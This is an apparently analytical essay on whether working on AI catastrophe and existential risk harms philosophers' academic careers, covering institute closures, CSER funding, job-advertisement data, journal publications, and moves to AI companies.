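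GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It gives no reason in its own history, and neither GPI nor Oxford seems to have given one publicly elsewhere. There is no public evidence that the faculty or the donors were responsible, though readers who know about FHI may suspect the faculty and those who know about FTX may suspect the donors. The closure does undermine a conclusion that some people drew from GPI's survival in 2024, that an institute of this kind would be safe at Oxford if it behaved like a normal academic one.

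### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Price founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and they set out to change the subject's reputation. When Price made his remark about "flakey" topics, Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be going unexamined because they seemed flakey. Price writes that they decided to use Cambridge's good name, and those of their distinguished supporters, as a "reputational counterweight". They hoped to make neglected risks respectable enough for researchers to find out which ones deserved attention and which could safely be ignored. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy and Rees was Astronomer Royal, so they could risk some of their reputation, but a junior researcher at CSER would be relying on theirs.

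By 2021 Cambridge was presenting CSER's work as evidence of the social impact of its philosophy research. Britain's national research assessment judges social impact by case studies, which universities submit for each subject, and Cambridge submitted one called *Existential Risk* under Philosophy. The university credited CSER with helping to create a parliamentary group for future generations and with influencing the European Commission's policy on AI. It also described a report on malicious uses of AI, written jointly with FHI, after which OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results. Cambridge attributed all of this to research by CSER's philosophers, and it listed Currie's paper on creativity among the six works behind it.

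Such a case study can matter a lot to a department, because the government uses the results to distribute research money and universities use them to advertise. In 2021, publications counted for 60% of a department's result and social impact for 25%. A department with 20 philosophers had to submit about 50 publications but only three case studies, so each case study made up about 8% of the result, roughly seven times the 1.2% for each publication.

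Departments pick their strongest examples, so Cambridge evidently didn't expect existential risk to embarrass it in front of a national panel of philosophers. That is good evidence that the subject was no longer in a reputation trap there, if it ever had been. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because case studies earn marks mainly for influence outside universities, and a committee choosing a new lecturer may care much more about a candidate's articles.

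The university also got the credit, rather than the people who had done the work. Cambridge named nine researchers in the case study, and seven of them had research posts, mostly as research associates or senior research associates. The other two were Price, a professor of philosophy, and Partha Dasgupta, an emeritus professor of economics. Currie had left in August 2018, but Cambridge could still count his paper.

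CSER has had to keep looking for money. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant from that institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute's support paid for a five-year director's post that CSER could not otherwise have filled. Matthew Connelly started in July 2023 but soon left to become a vice-dean at Columbia. The advertisement for his successor, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered an initial one-year term, with the case for a permanent post depending on the success of a new master's course in global risk.

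The centre's position has since improved. It now has a director, the political scientist S. M. Amadae, and the master's course is running. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* reports that the entrepreneur Carl Feinberg has endowed a professorship of global risk with a multi-million-dollar gift. Rees called the gift a step towards making CSER "a permanent feature of the University". An endowment pays a salary out of investment income, so the professor's salary will not depend on winning grants.

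Junior jobs at CSER are still insecure. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, an advertisement that closed in February 2026, offered three years' funding in the first instance. In July the university advertised for a fixed-term teaching associate to support the master's course, in *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026). These jobs are not obviously for philosophers, either. The skills suggested for the assistant professor included systems modelling, scenario exercises and policy for reducing risk, and CSER now belongs to an interdisciplinary institute for technology and humanity. The founders may have made existential risk respectable at Cambridge without creating many permanent jobs for philosophers who study it.

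### Closures and careers

A university deciding whether to close an institute considers money, administration and its relations with the director, whereas a tenure committee judges one person's record. FHI's researchers were on temporary contracts, so the closure did not involve a tenure decision about any of them. Institutes with no connection to existential risk close too. University College London announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, a centre for the arts and humanities, because the institute was not financially sustainable, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes 'utopian' Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026).

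An institute's closure, or the trouble that leads to it, can still hurt a researcher indirectly. One former FHI employee resigned before it closed, partly to avoid being associated with it, and mentioned reputation among the reasons. Others may have had to explain FHI to interviewers who knew it only from headlines about Bostrom's email. In both cases the harm would come from association with the institute, so a philosopher who wrote about AI catastrophe from an ordinary department would avoid it.

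The three histories are much better evidence about the risks of donor-funded, fixed-term jobs. Such a job needs both a donor willing to pay for it and a university willing to take the money. FHI had willing donors when Oxford stopped it from hiring. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's Covid forecasting, was also offered philanthropic money to expand that project to the whole world, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

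A donor can also disappear quickly, as Bankman-Fried's collapse showed. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where he and his allies were planning to give huge sums to longtermist causes. By the end of the year the money was gone and his beneficiaries were explaining their links to a fraud. The number of academic jobs lost as a result is hard to estimate. FHI was already unable to hire freely, and Ough does not identify any post there that was funded by FTX.

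The institutes also shared donors. Open Philanthropy supported both FHI and GPI, and the Future of Life Institute supported both FHI and CSER. If one large donor withdrew, a postdoc who lost a job at one institute might well find that the others had stopped hiring too.

Senior people can withstand these disruptions. Vivalt was on leave from the University of Toronto while she directed GPI, so she had a job to go back to. Postdocs whose contracts run out have to apply for their next job with the papers they have already published, and those at FHI may not have had many.

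## What job advertisements, journals and appointments show

Researchers who wanted to stay in academia after those fixed-term posts had to apply to ordinary departments, which have been advertising many more jobs in AI. For *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter had a language model search the advertisements posted on PhilJobs between 2013 and 2026 for AI and related terms. The share of advertisements mentioning them rose from about 1% to 16%, but not steadily. It peaked in 2020, then fell and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes the fall to the pandemic. The number of AI jobs held up, but departments posted more jobs overall in 2021 and 2022 as hiring resumed, which lowered AI's share.

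Junior posts (tenure-track, fixed-term and postdoctoral) have made up more than half of the AI advertisements since 2015. The last full year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones was 2016. Lassiter takes this as a sign that departments see AI as a long-term investment.

Lassiter estimates that about 11% of the advertisements the search matched are not about AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 19%. Removing 11% would reduce 16 advertisements in every 100 to about 14. The search also missed relevant advertisements at a rate of about 2%. If that means 2% of the 84 it did not match, adding them back brings the total close to 16 again. False matches were more common before 2019, so correcting for them would make the growth look steeper. Lassiter puts the uncertainty for any one year at 10–15% of that year's figure, which is far too little to explain a sixteenfold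 rise.

Brian Leiter, who writes the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, puts the share of advertisements at more than 20%, higher than Lassiter's figure for 2025. He expects the boom to produce "a lot of weak appointments" because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. Nate Meyvis replied in *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers* (2026) that nobody has long experience with generative AI, and that philosophers have often provided intellectual leadership when everyone was ignorant. If Leiter is right about the shortage, someone who has spent years learning about machine learning in order to write about AI takeover should be a strong candidate, provided that committees count such work as expertise in AI.

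### What departments want when they ask for AI

Some people have defended AI jobs in philosophy by playing down existential risk. In 2023, readers of the Daily Nous post *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise* argued about whether departments were chasing a fashion. One anonymous ethicist complained that departments should hire people to work on real problems and not on "the imagined risk of a paperclip apocalypse", a thought experiment in which a machine destroys humanity to make paperclips. Another commenter, sahpa, answered that existential risk is only a small part of AI ethics and that many people consider it too speculative. Cameron Buckner urged a sceptical job-seeker to give the field a chance, saying that most of its interesting questions had nothing to do with "singularity or existential threat speculation".

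Neither of them said that a department should turn down a philosopher who works on extinction, and Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher in the discussion, called dismissive attitudes to the risk "radically overconfident". A few blog comments cannot show what hiring committees think. Still, it is a little discouraging that people sympathetic to the field thought it would look better if existential risk were less prominent.

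Nobody seems to have counted the advertisements that name AI safety, alignment or existential risk. Some do, such as the one for the tenure-track post in "AI Ethics or Safety". If, as an illustration, one in twenty of the AI advertisements did so, they would make up 0.8% of all philosophy advertisements, a smaller share than AI as a whole had in 2013.

However, an advertisement's wording only loosely predicts who gets the job. Nick Byrd told Daily Nous readers that he had accepted a tenure-track post whose listed research areas included the ethics of AI, robotization and algorithms, although he had no publications on AI. He suggested that some departments mention AI because administrators might not otherwise approve a post. Shay Allen Logan said much the same about his own dean, and guessed that many of these jobs would not exist without administrators' enthusiasm. Catherine Stinson tells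 graduating students to get one line about AI on their CVs and apply anyway.

All this probably helps a philosopher of AI catastrophe get considered. If the department mostly wanted another colleague and the dean wanted the post to mention AI, neither may care much which part of AI the candidate studies. But such loosely defined jobs are also open to philosophers of mind or language with one paper on chatbots, and a committee that thinks extinction is too speculative can easily choose one of them.

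Timing is also a risk for anyone choosing a dissertation topic now. Regina Rini compared the boom to bioethics in the 1970s, when new medical technology alarmed the public and departments hired quickly, sometimes before candidates were fully qualified. Supply eventually caught up, and bioethics is now as crowded as most of philosophy. In 2023 Rini expected the shortage of candidates in AI ethics to last about five years. A student who starts a PhD in 2026 and takes the usual five to seven years will finish in 2031 at the earliest, after the shortage was expected to end.

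### What the journals have published

Philosophy journals publish work on AI catastrophe. The Global Priorities Institute lists 13 items by philosophers under risks from AI, and six of them appeared in journals: three in *Philosophical Studies* and one each in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophy Compass* and *AI & Society*. The other seven were four working papers, a conference paper, a submission to a United Nations body and a paper listed without a journal. *Philosophical Studies* and *The Philosophical Quarterly* are well-regarded general journals, and an article in either would help most applicants for a junior job.

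None of the six appeared in *Philosophical Review*, *Mind* or *Noûs*. Papers on the neighbouring subjects of longtermism, existential risk in general and population ethics have done better. Of the 40 items under that heading, 19 were published or forthcoming in journals, including *Noûs*, *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. *Noûs* also published several papers on how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, a problem in decision theory that is important to longtermists.

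Adam Bales, Elliott Thornley and Thorstad wrote or co-wrote ten of the 13 AI items, so the comparison is mostly about three people and a subject that few philosophers had touched, and the gap may not reflect a penalty for mentioning AI. The gap also fits the suggestion that recasting the topic as ordinary philosophy helps. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), Bales concedes that philosophers are often badly placed to say how likely a takeover is. He asks instead what it means for AI to gain power and for humans to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. An editor who thinks predictions about AI belong in computer science could still accept that as philosophy.

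Some of the papers in the best journals argue that people overrate the risk or the value of reducing it. Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is one of the three in *Philosophical Studies*, and his criticisms of the case for preventing extinction appeared in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, two of the leading journals in moral philosophy. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's best-known defence of longtermism appeared in a collection that Greaves co-edited. These examples don't show that critics have an advantage at the journals, because authors often choose to publish in a collection. *Ethics* also published Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, which supports a view many longtermists would welcome, that tiny chances of vast benefits can outweigh smaller certain ones.

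A list of publications can't show how often journals rejected this work. The two rejections that Thorstad described on the podcast are not on GPI's list. Journals may have rejected a working paper, referees may still be reviewing it, or its author may never have submitted it. Finding out whether editors treat the topic unfairly would require the journals' own records of submissions and decisions.

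Evidence on whether editors can find qualified referees is limited. The reader whose email prompted the 2023 discussion had a friend with no experience of AI whom top journals were asking to review papers on it. Emily Sullivan, who had handled AI submissions in the philosophy of science for about three and a half years, said that finding qualified referees was no harder than in several other areas of that field. Her experience makes long delays seem less likely, though her submissions were presumably not mostly about catastrophe, which may have fewer qualified referees.

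The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has given philosophers another way to publish. *AISN #28* (2023), the center's newsletter, reports that it paid a dozen philosophers to spend seven months on the subject in 2023, and that they wrote 21 papers. The fellows also started a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which drew more than 30 submissions. One of them edited it with the center's director. Both editors already thought the subject worth publishing, which removes one obstacle, but a committee that knows this might give less weight to a paper in the issue.

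The guest speakers advertised in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* included Peter Railton, L. A. Paul and Lara Buchak, all prominent philosophers at leading American universities. If the subject were in a reputation trap, philosophers of their standing would stay away from it. However, giving a talk takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to hiring people in the audience.

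### Where the philosophers went

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) listed thirteen philosophers in research or leadership posts across the June 2022 and last versions of its *Our team* page. The table leaves out the philosophy students whom GPI supported as scholars, unless they later joined the staff.

| Latest known position | Philosophers |
|---|---|
| University faculty | Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves, David Thorstad |
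| Other university research post | Christian Tarsney, Elliott Thornley |
| Outside universities | Adam Bales, William MacAskill |
| Still at GPI on its last list | Tomi Francis, Andreas Mogensen, Bradford Saad, Teruji Thomas, Hayden Wilkinson, Timothy Williamson |

Greaves directed GPI and is a professor at Oxford, so her career shows little about the prospects of junior philosophers. Barrett, like Thorstad, is an assistant professor at Vanderbilt. Tarsney is a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. Thornley is a postdoctoral associate at MIT, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*. Bales is at Google DeepMind. MacAskill's entry in the table is based on a reader's suggestion to Daily Nous that he is at Forethought, the non-profit where Ord works.

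Of the twelve people other than Greaves, two (17%) are known to have moved into faculty jobs. If all six who were still at GPI on its last list have since found such jobs, the total would be eight (67%). About 40% of recent philosophy PhDs have permanent academic posts, so the GPI group could have done much worse than average or much better.

Thorstad and Barrett, the two who got faculty jobs, were not obviously hired for believing that AI is dangerous. Thorstad is a sceptic who credits his job to other work. Barrett's post is in philosophy and political science, and most of his papers on GPI's list are about political philosophy and moral uncertainty. Bales and Thornley wrote most of the institute's philosophy papers on AI risk. Bales went to a company and Thornley to a fixed-term post. A career penalty for taking AI catastrophe seriously would produce this pattern.

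Several other things would also explain these outcomes. Thornley was still a GPI scholar in 2022, when Thorstad and Barrett were already postdocs, so he had been looking for permanent jobs for less time. Bales may have preferred DeepMind. Thornley's case also shows that some academic employers don't mind the topic. He says publicly that working on the existential safety of AI is the most effective way to reduce existential risk, and MIT hired him as a postdoc, though that is a much smaller commitment than a tenure-track job.

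The CAIS fellows are harder to trace. The fellowship's news items link ten philosophers to its research, without calling all of them fellows: Mitchell Barrington, William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow, Simon Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Cameron Kirk-Giannini, Nicholas Laskowski, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Thornley. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks 2022) offered $60,000 grants to PhD students and postdocs, but at least two of the fellows were more senior. According to a post by Kirk-Giannini, during the fellowship he was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark and Goldstein was an associate professor at Australian Catholic University. Those jobs cannot count as results of the fellowship, but they do show that two philosophers with faculty posts thought the work worth the risk.

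Of the others, Long now runs Eleos AI, a non-profit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, and Thornley is at MIT. CAIS's news about the fellowship ends in October 2023 and does not cover what happened to the remaining six. D'Alessandro called the fellowship extremely enlightening and productive. He told Daily Nous readers that Open Philanthropy had paid for it after FTX collapsed and that he did not expect another.

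Even a complete record of both groups could not isolate the topic's effect, because both programmes chose promising people. A comparison with philosophers who nearly won these fellowships and went on to study something else would be more informative. CAIS and Oxford presumably know who those philosophers were, but neither seems to have published such a comparison.

### Jobs at AI companies

Philosophers who fail to get an academic post, or no longer want one, may now be able to work at AI companies instead. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) listed nine at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March. It added Harvey Lederman in July, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models. Meyer's *First the revenge of the trades, now the humanities are laughing* summarises a New York Times article that reported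 half a dozen or more philosophers at each company and quoted Chalmers as saying that demand for philosophers with AI training exceeds supply. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

These numbers are small. The two companies hired about a dozen philosophers over several years, while American philosophy departments hired roughly 410 permanent faculty for 2023–24 alone. The Economist quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi calling departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging". In Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*, Leiter called this obvious nonsense, since there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs, and asked for actual figures. In *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, Aaron Kagan,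 who has a PhD in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta, also doubts the press's picture of a new career path.

The total also depends on who counts as a philosopher and what counts as a job. Readers of Daily Nous proposed adding part-time consultants, policy researchers, a lawyer who had not finished her philosophy PhD, and the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Other readers, commenting on Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026), pointed out that the newspaper had blurred the prospects of people with philosophy degrees and those with philosophy doctorates. Many of the jobs also deal with topics other than catastrophe, such as AI welfare, policy, or how models should treat their users.

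Still, even a modest chance of a job outside academia can change whether the topic is worth the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a philosopher would have a 40% chance of a permanent academic post with a conventional topic and a 30% chance with AI catastrophe. If one in five of those who choose AI catastrophe and miss out on a post finds work at an AI company or non-profit, that adds 14 percentage points, for a 44% chance of either kind of job. The topic still lowers the chance of an academic post by ten points. Someone who would be just as happy at a company might accept that, but the extra 14 points don't help someone who only wants to work in a philosophy department.

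Some philosophers can work on AI and keep an academic post. Lederman, who has been on leave from the University of Texas, says he will go on teaching at New York University. Atoosa Kasirzadeh combines an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon with part-time research at DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. Lisa Miracchi Titus had tenure at the University of Pennsylvania and now works on AI policy at Meta, so not everyone who leaves academia has failed to get a permanent post.

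Company jobs are also open to fewer philosophers than the publicity suggests. One Daily Nous reader, about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance, said that most of the company jobs he found required hands-on programming, which he had not learned. Taking such a job could also harm a philosopher's reputation. A reader commenting on the New York Times article was uneasy about how far effective altruism seemed to be "baked into all this", and worried about its "baggage". Members of a hiring committee might share that suspicion if the philosopher later wanted to return to a department. Returning is possible, though. Another reader mentioned Pak-Hang Wong, who spent time in industry and now has an academic job again.
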